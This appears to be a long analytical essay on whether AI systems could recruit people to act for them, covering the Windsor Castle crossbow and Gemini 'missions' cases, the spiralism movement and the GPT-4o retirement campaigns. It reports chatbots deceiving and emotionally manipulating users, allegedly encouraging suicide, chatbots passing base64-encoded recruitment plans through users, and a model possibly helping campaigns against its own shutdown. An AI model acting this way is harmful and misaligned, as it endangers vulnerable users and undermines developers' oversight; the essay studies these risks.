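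Attachment, however, binds one person to one persona. The woman with the parcel can't pass on her eight months of conversations to a friend, who has no reason to run errands for a chatbot she has never used. To have a thousand attached helpers, an AI would need a thousand separate relationships. Software could manage that, but the helpers wouldn't be a group, because they wouldn't know each other and each might be attached to a persona with its own name and memories. The five talented friends would have to share one AI, which seems plausible if their relationship with it is a friendship and less so if it is a romance.

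Someone who becomes convinced that AI systems deserve help can convince a sister or a colleague without the AI taking part or even running at the time. Believers in a cause can also meet and divide up the work, so they are better suited to tasks that need many people. But people who recruit have to talk about what they believe, which makes a movement harder to hide than a private relationship.

Winning converts is also hard. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* notes that religions have grown mostly through high birth rates, conquest and adoption by rulers, because most adults already hold beliefs that compete with the new one. Its author thinks an AI would win converts more easily than a human cult leader, since "a god that actually responds to prayers" is easier to sell. A commenter is less sure that words are enough, citing Charles Manson, who seemed to change what his followers valued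 but used drugs and power games to do it. Another replies that an AI could get around this by persuading one charismatic person to help.

Amodei worries about both motives. He asks whether powerful AIs could invent a religion and convert millions of people to it, and he lists romantic relationships with AIs among the early warning signs. He also suggests how attachment might lead to belief. He takes "AI girlfriends" and "AI psychosis" as evidence that today's models can already have a strong psychological influence, and he expects that a much more powerful model that had known people for years could bring many of them round to almost any ideology. His example is a dictator using such a model for propaganda, but the method would work just as well for an AI with its own aims. The AI could first win people's affection, one at a time, and then give them a belief that they could pass on to others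 who had never spoken to it.

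## Two cases of attachment: Windsor Castle in 2021 and Miami in 2025

Most of the arguments so far are about AI systems that don't exist yet, but two men have already fallen in love with a chatbot and then taken weapons to a place where they expected to use them. Jaswant Singh Chail broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle on Christmas Day 2021, and Jonathan Gavalas reportedly drove to a storage centre near Miami airport in September 2025. The evidence about Chail is much firmer because he pleaded guilty and a judge heard six days of psychiatric evidence about him. Most of what we know about Gavalas comes from a lawsuit that was still at an early stage in July 2026.

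### A plan that came before the chatbot

The fullest account of Chail's case is *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (Hilliard, 2023), which sets out the events by date, using Chail's messages, internet searches and journal.

Chail was 19 at the time. He said that he wanted revenge for the 1919 Amritsar massacre, in which troops under British command shot hundreds of unarmed Indians, and that a family visit to the city in 2018 had made him angry about it. He told a psychiatrist that in early 2021 he came up with a plan to kill the Queen, partly to give his life a purpose. That spring he applied unsuccessfully to the armed forces and the Ministry of Defence Police, and he later accepted that he had made some of these applications to get close to the royal family.

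In September he searched online for "Sandringham Christmas". Sandringham was one of the Queen's country houses. He tried to get a gun on the dark web, then bought a crossbow on 9 November and had it sent to a workplace instead of his home. In a laboratory test at 20 metres, its bolt went five and a half inches into simulated flesh.

Chail joined Replika, an app for creating companion chatbots, on 2 December, more than three weeks after he bought the crossbow. He called his companion Sarai. On 5 December he told it that he was an assassin and asked whether it still loved him. On 11 December Sarai asked what would happen once he had achieved his purpose, and he said he would probably die. It replied that it wanted to prevent that and that his purpose was to live. Two days later he asked if it thought he was mad, delusional or insecure, and it said it didn't. On 17 December he told it that he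 believed his purpose was to assassinate the Queen.

He sometimes doubted the relationship. On 18 December he suggested to Sarai that it loved him only because of its programming, and it answered that it was "a robot through and through". The next day it told him that their love was real.

On 22 December Chail asked whether he could go after his target earlier than planned. Sarai reassured him that this would be all right, and he replied that they might meet sooner and be together forever. He booked a train to Windsor the same day and left the next morning, telling his family he was about to start training with the Royal Marines. On 24 December he told Sarai he would die the next day. It said it would never let that happen, but agreed that they would be united in death.

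He wrote in his journal that he had been lying to almost everyone except Sarai, and that Sarai had told him his target would be at a castle. That is the closest thing to practical help in Hilliard's account, but it added little because anyone might guess that the Queen would be at a castle.

Two of the most widely repeated quotations from the case come only from press reports of what the prosecution told the court. Newspapers quoted Sarai as saying "I'm impressed" when Chail called himself an assassin, and "That's very wise" when he said his purpose was to kill the Queen. Hilliard describes both conversations but includes neither reply. The quotations make the chatbot sound keener on the plan than Hilliard's account does.

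Chail used a rope ladder to get into the castle grounds. At 08:06 on Christmas Day he sent his sister and about thirty other people a video announcing the planned killing. A few minutes later a police officer saw him walking slowly through the private grounds in a metal mask and asked if he could help. Chail said he was there to kill the Queen. He dropped his loaded crossbow when the officer told him to.

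In police interviews two months later, Chail said that he had changed his mind while hiding in what he considered the perfect position. He said he had remembered Sarai telling him that his purpose was to live, and had come out to give himself up. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Windsor Castle intruder pleads guilty to threatening to kill Her late Majesty* instead credits police intervention. Chail had an obvious reason to prefer his own version, and he was still saying that he was there to kill the Queen as he surrendered. But the message he remembered is in the conversation of 11 December, and Hilliard accepted that it was why Chail abandoned the plan.

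If that is right, Sarai's clearest effect on Chail's actions was to stop him. But its influence was erratic. He kept preparing for two weeks after it first told him that his purpose was to live, and during that time it also reassured him about going early.

### What the psychiatrists and the judge made of it

The three psychiatrists who gave evidence disagreed about whether Chail was psychotic. Dr Brown and Dr Hafferty, who had both been in charge of his care at Broadmoor, a high-security psychiatric hospital, thought he was. Hafferty believed that psychosis and depression had critically impaired his judgement and his control over his actions. Professor Blackwood, whom the prosecution had instructed, thought Chail was a lonely and naive 19-year-old who was angry, frustrated and at most moderately depressed, but not psychotic.

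Much of the disagreement was about three men and a woman whom Chail said he had seen and heard since childhood and thought of as angels. After his arrest, he said he believed the woman and his Replika companion were the same person. Blackwood argued that Chail knew the figures were unreal and could summon them when he wanted company. He also thought Chail had always been able to recognise that Sarai was an AI, and cited the message in which Chail wondered whether it loved him only because of its programming.

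Hilliard mostly agreed with the doctors who had treated Chail. The woman had disappeared only after Chail began taking antipsychotic drugs, and the prospect of losing her had distressed him. Hilliard reasoned that Chail could have called her back if he had controlled her. Hilliard also accepted Hafferty's point that although Chail sometimes tested whether Sarai was real, he ignored the answers and kept saying they would be together after his death. Hilliard concluded that Chail was psychotic by 25 December and was deluded in believing that he was talking to an angel through the chatbot.

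But Hilliard did not think the illness had produced the plan. He put the start of the psychosis no earlier than September, months after Chail had first thought of killing the Queen and tried to get closer to her. He concluded that the psychosis had developed around ideas Chail already had, so Chail still bore significant responsibility.

The experts disagreed less about the chatbot's influence. Brown thought Chail would have been particularly vulnerable to Sarai's apparent encouragement because he was lonely, depressed and suicidal. Blackwood rejected the diagnosis of psychosis but thought the chatbot's supportive programming may have reinforced Chail's intentions. Chail told Brown that the angels, including Sarai, had encouraged him but had never told him to kill the Queen, and that the hope of joining Sarai in the afterlife had been quite a big motive. Hilliard gave weight to that hope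 when he assessed Chail's state of mind, but he made no finding that the chatbot had caused the attack.

Attachment therefore seems to have changed what the attack meant to Chail more than it changed the plan. He had wanted revenge and a purpose, and by the end he also expected to die and be with Sarai. Looking forward to death may have made him harder to deter, even though he had already chosen the weapon and the target.

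How much we can learn about other users from this case depends partly on whether Blackwood or Hilliard was right about the psychosis. If Blackwood was right, a chatbot helped strengthen a violent intention in someone who knew he was talking to software. In Hilliard's view, Sarai took over the role of a figure who had been with Chail since childhood, which would help explain how he became so devoted to an app in three weeks. Few other users would come to a chatbot with a relationship like that.

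Chail had pleaded guilty to an offence under the Treason Act 1842, possession of an offensive weapon and making threats to kill. In October 2023 Hilliard sentenced him to nine years in custody and a further five on licence. He was to stay at Broadmoor until he was well enough to move to prison.

### The missions near Miami airport

Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Jupiter, Florida, ran the daily operations of his father's debt-relief company. He died by suicide on 2 October 2025. On 4 March 2026 his father, Joel, sued Google and its parent company Alphabet for wrongful death and product liability, alleging that Google's chatbot, Gemini, had sent his son on armed missions and then encouraged him to kill himself. Most of the details come from the complaint, but *The Wall Street Journal* also reviewed transcripts of the chats. *Gemini Said They Could Only Be Together if He Killed Himself*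 (Jargon, 2026) reports that the father found the logs on his son's computer and that they came to 2,000 printed pages.

Gavalas was going through a divorce. Chow (2026) reports in *Our Bond Is the Only Thing That's Real* that police had arrested him in January 2025 on a charge of domestic violence, to which he pleaded not guilty. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, says Gavalas had no history of mental illness.

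He began using Gemini in August for ordinary things such as shopping and travel. The Miami Herald's *Lawsuit* draws on the complaint to describe how this changed. On 12 August he tried Gemini's voice mode, which responds to the emotion in a user's voice, and told Gemini it was "way too real". The next day Google introduced a feature that let Gemini remember earlier conversations. Two days later he upgraded to the premium version for $250 a month.

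Gavalas named the chatbot Xia, and it began to call him its husband and king. According to Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* (2026), the complaint says he never asked for this persona. It also alleges that Gemini told him federal agents were watching him and that his father was a foreign intelligence asset.

For the first mission, Gemini allegedly told Gavalas that a humanoid robot was arriving by air and that a truck would take it to a storage centre in Doral, near the airport. He was to intercept the truck and stage a "catastrophic accident" that would destroy the vehicle and leave no witnesses. According to the complaint, he made the 90-minute drive on 29 September with knives and tactical gear, but went home when no truck came.

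On 1 October Gemini allegedly sent him back to the building for a medical mannequin, which it said was its body, and gave him a door code. When the code didn't work, Gemini told him the mission had been compromised and he should withdraw. According to the complaint, it then presented death as the way for them to be together, and he died the next day.

Gavalas had asked Gemini in August whether they were role-playing. According to the complaint, it answered no and called the question a "classic dissociation response", as if his doubt were a symptom. When he sent it a photograph of a car's number plate, it claimed to look the plate up in a database and told him that the people from the Miami operation had followed him home. International Business Times UK points out that the database doesn't exist. When the truck didn't appear, Gemini allegedly blamed surveillance by the Department of Homeland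 Security and gave him new objectives.

The companies and addresses that Gemini named were real, and Edelson argues that this helped to convince Gavalas. If he had driven to Doral and found no building, he might have realised that the story was a fantasy.

Gavalas's death and his long conversations with Gemini are not in doubt, and journalists have read some of those conversations. The trips are less certain, because in Jargon's account the evidence that he went to meet the truck is that he told the chatbot he had. No one can know what he would have done if a truck had arrived with a driver in it. According to the headline of *Google Gemini was a deadly ‘AI wife’ for this 36-year-old* (O'Brien, 2026), he resisted the call for an attack, but the article describes him going to the site and finding no truck.

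### Google's reply and the state of the lawsuit

Google's *Our statement on the Gavalas lawsuit* says the company's models generally perform well in difficult conversations of this kind but aren't perfect. It also says Gemini told Gavalas it was an AI and referred him to a crisis hotline many times. A spokesperson told Chow that the conversations were part of a long fantasy role-play.

The transcripts partly support Google. Jargon reports that Gemini reminded Gavalas several times that it was a language model engaged in fictional role-play, and that at times it tried to end the conversation. These interruptions are hard to reconcile with the complaint's claim, quoted by CBS News' *Google faces first lawsuit alleging its AI chatbot encouraged a Florida man*, that Google designed Gemini to "never break character". However, the story started again afterwards.

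Calling the conversations role-play doesn't explain much, however, because in role-play both sides normally know they are playing. If the complaint is accurate, Gavalas asked whether they were role-playing and got the wrong answer. A user who hears on some days that his wife is a computer program, and on others that she needs him to rescue her, can choose which to believe. Chail made a similar choice when Sarai called itself a robot one day and said its love was real the next.

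Gemini's new memory may have made the problem worse. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a policy group, told Chow that a chatbot's safeguards seem to weaken as a conversation gets longer. According to the complaint, Google's systems flagged the account 38 times without restricting it.

Google asked the court to dismiss the case on 15 May 2026, arguing that a chatbot's changing output isn't a suitable target for a product liability claim, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026). In a further filing, reported on 16 July in MLex's *Google files reply in support of dismissing US case* (2026), the company said that the alleged hazard lay in words and ideas, and that the First Amendment prevents the government from censoring the use of expressive tools such as Gemini. The motion was still pending at that point. A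 ruling wouldn't establish whether the complaint is accurate, because at this stage a US court considers only whether the alleged facts, if true, would support a claim.

### The two cases compared

| | Chail, Windsor, 2021 | Gavalas, Miami, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who had the plan first | Chail, about ten months before he joined Replika | Gemini, according to the complaint |
| Who set the task | Chail | Gemini, which allegedly chose the place and the target |
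| What the chatbot supplied | Affection, reassurance about his sanity and timing, and the hope of meeting after death, but also the idea that his purpose was to live | Affection, real addresses, invented intelligence and an explanation for each failure, but also reminders that it was an AI |
| What ended the attempt | By his own account, remembering what Sarai had said; a police officer then arrested him | No truck came on the first trip, and the door code failed on the second |
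| Basis for the account | Guilty pleas, messages, a journal and a judge's findings | A complaint that no court has tested, and transcripts that journalists have read |

Chail's case is better known than Gavalas's, but it is weaker evidence on whether an AI could get people to act for it. Without Sarai, Chail would still have had a crossbow, a target and a date in mind, though he might have been less willing to die, or might have had no reason to stop. If the complaint is right, Gavalas would have had no reason to go to Doral without Gemini.

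The complaint also describes Gavalas as willing to take considerable risks. In September he had signed an agreement under which prosecutors would drop the domestic violence charge if, among other conditions, he had no access to weapons and avoided arrest. He allegedly drove to Doral with knives soon afterwards, and went back two days later even though the first trip had come to nothing. He received no payment for this and was himself paying to use the chatbot.

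The missions failed because what Gemini described wasn't there. Gavalas seems to have been ready to go wherever it told him, which suggests that an AI without money could find someone to send. The case is weaker evidence that he would have been useful, because he never reached the point of having to stop a truck and kill its driver, which is harder than driving to an address and waiting.

### A journey to New York

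Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man from New Jersey, died in March 2025 after setting out to meet a chatbot. Reuters reported in August that he had been talking on Facebook Messenger to "Big sis Billie", a persona created by Meta. He had had a stroke some years earlier and no longer thought as clearly as he once had. The chatbot told him that it was real, invited him to its apartment in New York, and gave him an address and a door code. His wife tried to persuade him not to go. He fell on his way to catch a train, injured his head and neck, and died after three days on life support.

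Wongbandue was barely an intermediary, since he carried no weapon and had no task beyond turning up. But his case supports one part of the account of Gavalas, because it shows that a chatbot's invitation can be enough to persuade someone to leave home, even against the advice of a person he lives with. In both cases the chatbot supplied a door code. A code makes a story more convincing, and a language model can produce one whether or not the door exists.

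Another lawsuit concerns Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman in Connecticut whose son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her in 2025. O'Brien reports that, according to her heirs, ChatGPT intensified her son's paranoid delusions and helped direct them at her. That would be a grave failure, but as O'Brien describes the claim, the heirs don't allege that Soelberg killed her at ChatGPT's request.

### Whose plan each of these was

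Chail's case fits the pattern of a chatbot approving a plan the user already has. Sarai's reassurance on 22 December went slightly beyond approval, since Chail had asked for advice about timing, but the plan was still his own. Nothing suggests that Replika stood to gain from the Queen's death. Sarai also told Chail that his purpose was to live, which would have been an odd thing to say if it had been recruiting an assassin.

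Gavalas's case is harder to classify. Gemini allegedly told him for weeks that it was trapped and needed a body, though nobody had given it the goal of getting one. At first glance, the AI system appears to have had a goal of its own and sought a person's help with it.

But a system really working to get a body would have needed a real robot, and Gemini sent him to meet a truck that didn't exist. Accounts of the complaint even differ on whether he was supposed to capture the robot or destroy it. When the missions failed, Gemini changed the plot so that he would join it instead of getting it a body, much as a story continues when one plotline runs out. Anat Lior of Drexel University, a lawyer quoted by the Miami Herald, similarly describes AI as something built on data, with no purpose or agenda of its own.

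The transcripts are better evidence than the missing truck, because a confused system that did want a body might also have invented a truck. Gemini repeatedly told Gavalas that the scenario was fiction and sometimes tried to end the conversation, which would be strange if he were the only person it had recruited to help it. Most likely, then, the chatbot proposed a real journey as the next part of a story.

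Wongbandue's case fits there too. An invitation to visit follows naturally in a flirtatious conversation, and nothing the chatbot was doing depended on whether he arrived.

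## People who act for an AI out of belief

Chail and Gavalas each acted alone for a chatbot he loved. Belief could motivate more people than love, because believers can convert others. The closest thing to a test began in spring 2025, when many chatbot users started doing unpaid work to spread a loose set of ideas now known as *spiralism*.

### How the Spiral started

The name comes from Adele Lopez, a software engineer who read hundreds of Reddit accounts and described the pattern in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, a September 2025 post on the forum LessWrong. Cases often began with an ordinary conversation, according to Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența Artificială și-a creat propria religie, Spiralismul*, which summarises an August 2026 report in The Verge. The user told the chatbot personal things, then asked about its beliefs. The replies gradually turned to AI rights, the secrets of the universe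 and "the Spiral", a vague symbol of growth, self-awareness and unity among AIs. The chatbot often then asked the user to pass the message on.

Users came to believe they had awakened a hidden mind. Lucas Hansen, co-founder of CivAI, a non-profit that educates the public about AI, told The Verge that the chatbot would convince users they were among the pioneers of AI consciousness and had to speak up for AI rights. Many also received a title, usually "Flamebearer".

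Lopez traced the vast majority of cases to OpenAI's GPT-4o and found that they increased sharply around the start of April 2025. She mainly blames an update from 27 March. Adevărul's *Chatboții AI și-au creat propria religie* reports that she later asked several versions of GPT-4o the same question ten times each, and that mentions of spirals were about ten times as common in the later versions as in the earlier ones.

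The models' tendency to behave this way existed before the movement, so they did not pick it all up from followers' posts. TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism?* (2026) reports that Lopez produced similar behaviour in Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model whose training data ended in August 2024. The earliest case she knows of dates from November 2024.

### What followers did

In about 30% of cases the user and the chatbot went on to start some kind of project, Lopez writes in CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, a follow-up from March 2026. She considers that a high rate given the effort involved. The commonest projects were:

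- "Seeds", short prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in somebody else's chatbot. Lopez tried a few, and about half of them worked.
- "Spores", files describing one particular persona so that it could carry on in a new chat or on another company's model.
- Subreddits, Discord servers, websites and newsletters, along with long manifestos that the chatbot had mostly written.
- Campaigning for AI rights. One "AI Bill of Rights" on Reddit had ten items, including a right to memory and continuity.

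Some users also carried messages between chatbots, pasting one chatbot's reply into a comment for another user to paste into their own chatbot. "We are being used as copy and paste bots", one of them said. In one exchange, the chatbots switched to base64, a standard encoding that looks like gibberish but that any computer can decode. Lopez presumes the users no longer knew what they were posting.

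When she decoded the messages, she found a plan for recruiting people, with named roles and a schedule for posting three times a day on X and once a day on Reddit. Each recruit's first task was to paste a prompt into several AI systems and report what happened. A person could do all of this online. The messages also prohibited lethal force.

A few followers tried to make money. Adevărul mentions Patreon pages charging $3 to $11 a month, books on Amazon at around $20, and a custom bot called Architect that later became a messaging service. It is hard to tell how well any of this sold. These followers may not count as unpaid believers, though the chatbot wasn't paying them.

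### How many there were, and who was listening

Lopez had recorded 115 cases on Reddit by the time she discussed *The Rise of Parasitic AI* with readers in the comments under the post. She guessed that the true number was between 2,000 and tens of thousands, and The Verge later gave her estimate as about 10,000 at one point in 2025. Ten thousand people would be about one in 19,000 of ChatGPT's daily users, based on the figure of 190 million that Lopez uses.

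If 30% of 10,000 people started projects, there were about 3,000 projects. The real number is probably lower, because Lopez found her cases through public posts and would have missed users who believed in the Spiral but didn't post about it.

Rolling Stone, as quoted in The Week's *Spiralism is the new cult AI users are falling into*, described many followers as working together to spread a "techno-gospel". The Verge's later reporting suggests a much lonelier movement. According to Adevărul's summary of it, many of the accounts got little or no response, and some were apparently writing for a single human reader. Followers often founded their own subreddits because moderators of ordinary ones quickly removed their posts.

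Spiralism mostly failed to convert people. But an explicit purpose of many of the manifestos was to get spiralist ideas into the training data of future models, and web crawlers collect posts whether or not anyone has liked them. Lopez wants AI companies to leave the material out of training, which should be fairly easy because so much of it contains the same alchemical triangles.

The movement also shrank when it lost its main model. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, restored it within days for paying users, and permanently retired it from the app in February 2026. By March 2026, about half of the accounts Lopez was tracking had stopped posting about the Spiral. The Verge reported in August that posts had fallen sharply since February, but that about half of her original accounts were still active. If both figures describe the same accounts, most of the people who stayed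 after the first removal kept posting after the second, though less often.

### Altruism or self-importance

A commenter under Lopez's post objected to her comparison of these personas to parasites. The commenter argued that if you believed a humanlike mind was in trouble and that posting strange text on Reddit would help it, you would post the text. On this view, followers are giving a kind of humanitarian aid, and the only thing wrong with it is that their belief is probably false.

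Lopez agreed that followers were motivated largely by altruism and curiosity. But she thought they were also acting on an inflated sense of their own importance, which the chatbot had created and kept reinforcing. In her view, they believed that a new era was beginning and that they were special for being there early. The two kinds of motive are hard to separate from outside, and either could replace wages in Besley and Ghatak's economic model, where satisfaction takes the place of a bonus.

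The relationships also often turned romantic, with "friend" and "brother" the next most common descriptions. Lopez was surprised that habitual romantic role-play with AI didn't seem to make people more susceptible, while heavy cannabis use, psychedelics, mental illness and an interest in mysticism did. Amodei expects an AI to win someone's affection first and supply the ideology afterwards. Among spiralists, the affection seems to have come with the belief or after it, so many of them were both committed and attached intermediaries.

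### Did the chatbots want anything?

Gemini's requests to Gavalas came from a story it had developed with him alone. Spiralist chatbots asked thousands of people who didn't know each other for much the same things, though no user or company had told the chatbots to. Followers with very different interests posted about the same themes, and some were upset that others had "stolen" their insights. Lopez takes this as a sign that the models largely shaped what happened.

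Other commenters thought the humans were driving it. One compared the model to a convex mirror that enlarges half-formed ideas and sends them back. Lopez also found personas that opposed spiralism and seemed to be copying their users' opinions, which is some evidence for this view. When one user finally asked whether any of it had been real, the chatbot replied that it had only been trying to please, though Lopez suspects that this answer was also meant to please.

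She thinks the most likely explanation requires no intention. A persona that gets its user to post about it will produce more personas of the same kind, while others disappear when the chat ends. Over thousands of conversations, the first kind spreads, as a parasite can, without planning to. This would explain why the requests look purposeful even though there is little sign of any system working towards a result over many steps. The recruitment plan in base64 is the best evidence of intention, but a chatbot can write a plan without intending to carry it out.

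### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

Users who campaigned for GPT-4o had much more effect than the spiralists, mostly without being asked. OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and withdrew GPT-4o the same day without notice. Protests under the hashtag #keep4o spread within hours, and the company gave way in five days, according to Clubic's *Pourquoi l'abandon de ChatGPT-4o par OpenAI crée un tollé* (2026). It didn't restore everything, however. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) notes that from September OpenAI could move a sensitive conversation to a model other than the one the user had picked.

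Not all of these people were acting for the AI. Huiqian Lai of Syracuse University analysed 1,482 English-language posts from that first week for *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026). About a third of the posts treated the chatbot as more than a tool, and 22% described it as a companion, according to The Hans India's *Users mourn the loss of their 'romantic' companion as OpenAI retires GPT-4o*. Many of the others came from customers with ordinary grievances. One had used the model as a creative partner, and others complained that OpenAI had taken away their right to choose. Angry subscribers may have contributed as much as devoted ones to the quick reversal.

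The two groups are easier to tell apart in the second campaign. OpenAI announced on 29 January 2026 that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, which Clubic calculates as 800,000 people. A petition to keep the model collected more than 20,000 signatures. Fortune (2026) reports that when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, appeared on a live podcast, the host said thousands of messages about the model were coming in. In China, where users need special software to reach ChatGPT, fans wrote to OpenAI's investors, including Microsoft and SoftBank. OpenAI did not reverse its decision this time.

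Some campaigners are still active. On 7 October 2026 one of them proposed that OpenAI publish GPT-4o's trained parameters, according to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). That would make GPT-4o an *open-weight model*, which anybody can run without the developer seeing the conversations, and no company could retire it again.

GPT-4o may have played some part in the campaign for its own return. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" wrote that many of the private messages asking for the model's return were clearly written by GPT-4o, and found this "a bit hair raising". The simplest explanation is that people asked GPT-4o to write the messages because they liked using it for writing. Lopez is more concerned. She at first thought GPT-4o had found such a successful tactic by luck, but she is no longer sure, and she points out that future models will have information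 that it worked.

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher who considers the attachment itself a safety problem, because a model tuned to users' emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. This seems right even if the model has no such intention, since an AI that people will defend is harder to switch off. In August 2025, users got one switched back on, but they did it through posts and threats to cancel subscriptions, and the final decision was always OpenAI's.

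### An open request from AI agents

Unlike GPT-4o, the agents in the AI Village asked for help. They needed someone to host their 2025 reading in the park in person. Schiavo volunteered, mainly out of curiosity, and 23 people came.

This is the clearest example of people doing something in the physical world because AI systems asked them to. Taking part required very little belief. Schiavo didn't have to think the agents were conscious, and the audience only had to want an evening out. The agents were open about what they were and what the event was for, and a refusal would have harmed nobody. The event shows that a friendly, public request can find a volunteer, but a secret, illegal or dangerous one would need somebody with a much stronger motive.

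### Attacks that Islamic State guided by message

Human recruiters have found such people by text alone. In the mid-2010s, organisers for Islamic State, the jihadist group that then held territory in Syria and Iraq, used messaging apps to encourage and advise sympathisers in Europe whom they had often never met. In *Jihadi Terrorism in Europe* (2016), the Norwegian terrorism researchers Petter Nesser, Anne Stenersen and Emilie Oftedal counted 38 plots and attacks linked to the group between 2014 and October 2016, and found that 19 involved online instruction from members of its networks.

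Written messages can be enough to guide a person into violence, even when that person risks death or a long prison sentence. We can't tell from the count how often this works, because it includes only the people who went far enough for somebody to notice, and nobody knows how many others read the messages and did nothing.

The organisers also had many advantages that a chatbot lacks, the most important being an existing movement. Islamic State's propaganda, and decades of jihadist writing before it, had convinced many recruits before any organiser wrote to them. The organiser's job was to turn a believer into an attacker, which is a smaller step than starting with someone who wanted help with an everyday task.

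They also had a shared enemy, since recruits already held Western governments responsible for real wars, which they could see on the news. Spiralism barely had an enemy. One commenter under Lopez's post thought people should be grateful that these personas were so friendly, and would worry more about communities that pushed members towards something dangerous. A chatbot can invent an enemy, as Gemini allegedly did when it told Gavalas that federal agents were watching him, but only the user can see that enemy, and friends and family will keep saying it isn't there.

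The organisers could also promise recruits standing among their comrades. Islamic State publicly claimed attacks and called the attackers its soldiers, so a recruit could expect thousands of people to honour his name. A Flamebearer also gets a title, but from a chatbot that gives the same one to other users, and the post announcing it may get no replies.

The chatbots were better than the organisers at making believers of people who had shown no interest in the cause, including, in Lopez's account, some who had previously sneered at AI enthusiasts. They also asked much easier things of those believers. An AI system that adopted a cause people already cared about would be more worrying, because the cause would already have a movement, an enemy and comrades. The recruits might not know that they were dealing with an AI, since the organisers of the 2010s also communicated with recruits only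 through text on a phone.

### From posting to physical acts

Years before these cases, The Conversation's *Gods in the machine* warned that religious devotion to chatbots could lead to violence, because chatbots might ask followers to do dangerous or destructive things, or followers might read such a request into something harmless. Spiralism has produced very little of either. Nearly everything Lopez describes happened online. She mentions one case aimed more at changes in real life, but calls it atypical, and the man involved seems to have used only DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot.

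People sometimes turn out in person for an AI model. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes a funeral that about 200 people attended in a San Francisco warehouse on 2 August 2025, after Anthropic had shut off its model Claude 3 Sonnet. One speaker said that everything they were had perhaps come from listening to the model. The event drew almost nine times as many people as the AI Village reading, and no AI had asked for it. But the mourners came to say goodbye, and nothing they did that evening could have helped Claude.

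According to Brinsa, a user who thinks that a chatbot is conscious may conclude that it is suffering, feel responsible for rescuing it, and then act. His closest example, apart from Gavalas, is Adam Hourican, a former civil servant in Northern Ireland. After his cat died, Hourican began talking for hours a day to Ani, a character in xAI's chatbot Grok. According to a BBC investigation that Brinsa summarises, Ani told him that it could feel, that he had helped it towards full consciousness, and that xAI employees were monitoring them both. It named real people at the company, which he took as proof.

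Ani then allegedly told Hourican that people were coming to kill him and would make it look like suicide. At three in the morning he went outside with a hammer and a knife. Nobody was there, and he later said he could have hurt someone. He had armed himself because he believed the chatbot, without pay and apparently without checking the story. But he was trying to defend his own life, and although anyone he met would have been in danger, the chatbot would have gained nothing from it.

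## Whether persuaded people cost less than hired ones

Gavalas and the spiralists asked for no wages, but this usually saves little money, because most errands are cheap to hire out and some serious crimes cost less than a second-hand car. Getting somebody to act also takes more than wages, so an unpaid person can still require more resources than a hired one.

### What an errand costs

The best data on AI agents hiring people come from the marketplace RentAHuman. Mehta and Deshkumar downloaded the 303 task offers that were publicly visible on 20 February 2026, about two weeks after the site opened. The median offer was $25 per worker, and more than a third were under $10. Apart from two joke offers of around a million dollars, none was above $1,000.

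Finding applicants was easy. The median offer attracted 29, and one attracted 7,815. That may be the offer of $10 for a five-second video of a hand waving at the camera, which CzechCrunch reported in *Umělá inteligence si najímá lidi, jejími zaměstnanci chtějí být i Češi*. The man who posted the offer wrote that his AI agent wanted the video and that he had no idea why.

About a third of the offers (99) came through programmatic channels, meaning that a program connected directly to the site instead of someone filling in a web form. A person can also use such a connection, or tell an agent exactly what to post, so this doesn't prove that AI agents were acting alone. One account, which used the name Claude among others, posted 20 offers, typically 28 seconds apart. That looks automated, but the timing doesn't show who chose the tasks. The automated share could also be higher than a third,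 because a bot that works through an ordinary web browser looks like a person in these data.

The $25 is also only what posters offered, and few workers seem to have earned it. The offers had room for 12,049 workers. The study's counts don't quite agree, but they imply that between 0.8% and 2.4% of those places were filled. One of the two researchers applied for a job that involved following an Instagram page, followed it, sent a screenshot as proof and never got an answer. Reece Rogers, a reporter for *WIRED*, advertised himself at $5 an hour and got no requests, then spent two days applying for jobs and earned nothing, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*. He took a taxi to collect flyers that he was supposed to put up for 50 cents each, but they weren't ready. In December 2026 RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task* listed more than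 787,000 profiles but gave no number of finished jobs.

The study also covers a new site at only one point in time. More than half the offers dated from launch week, when many people were probably trying the site out. Workers could do over 90% of the tasks remotely, so the median is weak evidence of the price of physical errands.

The individual offers that journalists picked out are more useful for that, though they are not a random sample. The Pepsi delivery paid $25 for about half an hour, including the trip to the shop, and holding up a start-up's sign on a busy street for an hour paid $10 to $75 depending on the size of the city, according to CzechCrunch. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* lists $30 an hour for counting pigeons and $75 an hour for delivering cannabis sweets. An agent called Adi offered Rogers $110 to take flowers and marketing material to Anthropic's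 office, and sent him ten messages in 24 hours when he hesitated. These are roughly the prices one would expect to pay a courier, and an agent with a bank card could book one instead.

### What a crime costs

RentAHuman's prices mostly apply to work that is legal, or at least looks harmless. Sabotage in Europe provides better evidence of what people are paid for dangerous and illegal work. *Russia's Crime-Terror Nexus*, a 2025 report by the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism and the think tank GLOBSEC, covers 110 attacks and plots linked to Russia since 2022 and 131 people who took part. According to *Russia maintains network for hybrid warfare in Europe* (Vlasenko, 2025), recruitment happened mainly online, especially on Telegram, and recruits got anything from a few euros for spraying graffiti to much larger amounts for trying to damage critical infrastructure.

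RUSI's *Responding to Russian Sabotage Financing*, a paper from a British defence think tank, gives more exact figures. Recruiters have offered a few dollars for graffiti, $400 for installing a camera, and up to $10,000 for murder. A Canadian teenager received about $600 in Bitcoin for reconnaissance in Poland. Recruiters often offer Ukrainians about a tenth of what they offer recruits in Western Europe. Kinga Redlowska, one of the paper's authors, described these rates as "almost a pricing menu" in The Sun's *£10 for graffiti & £7,000 for MURDER* (2026).

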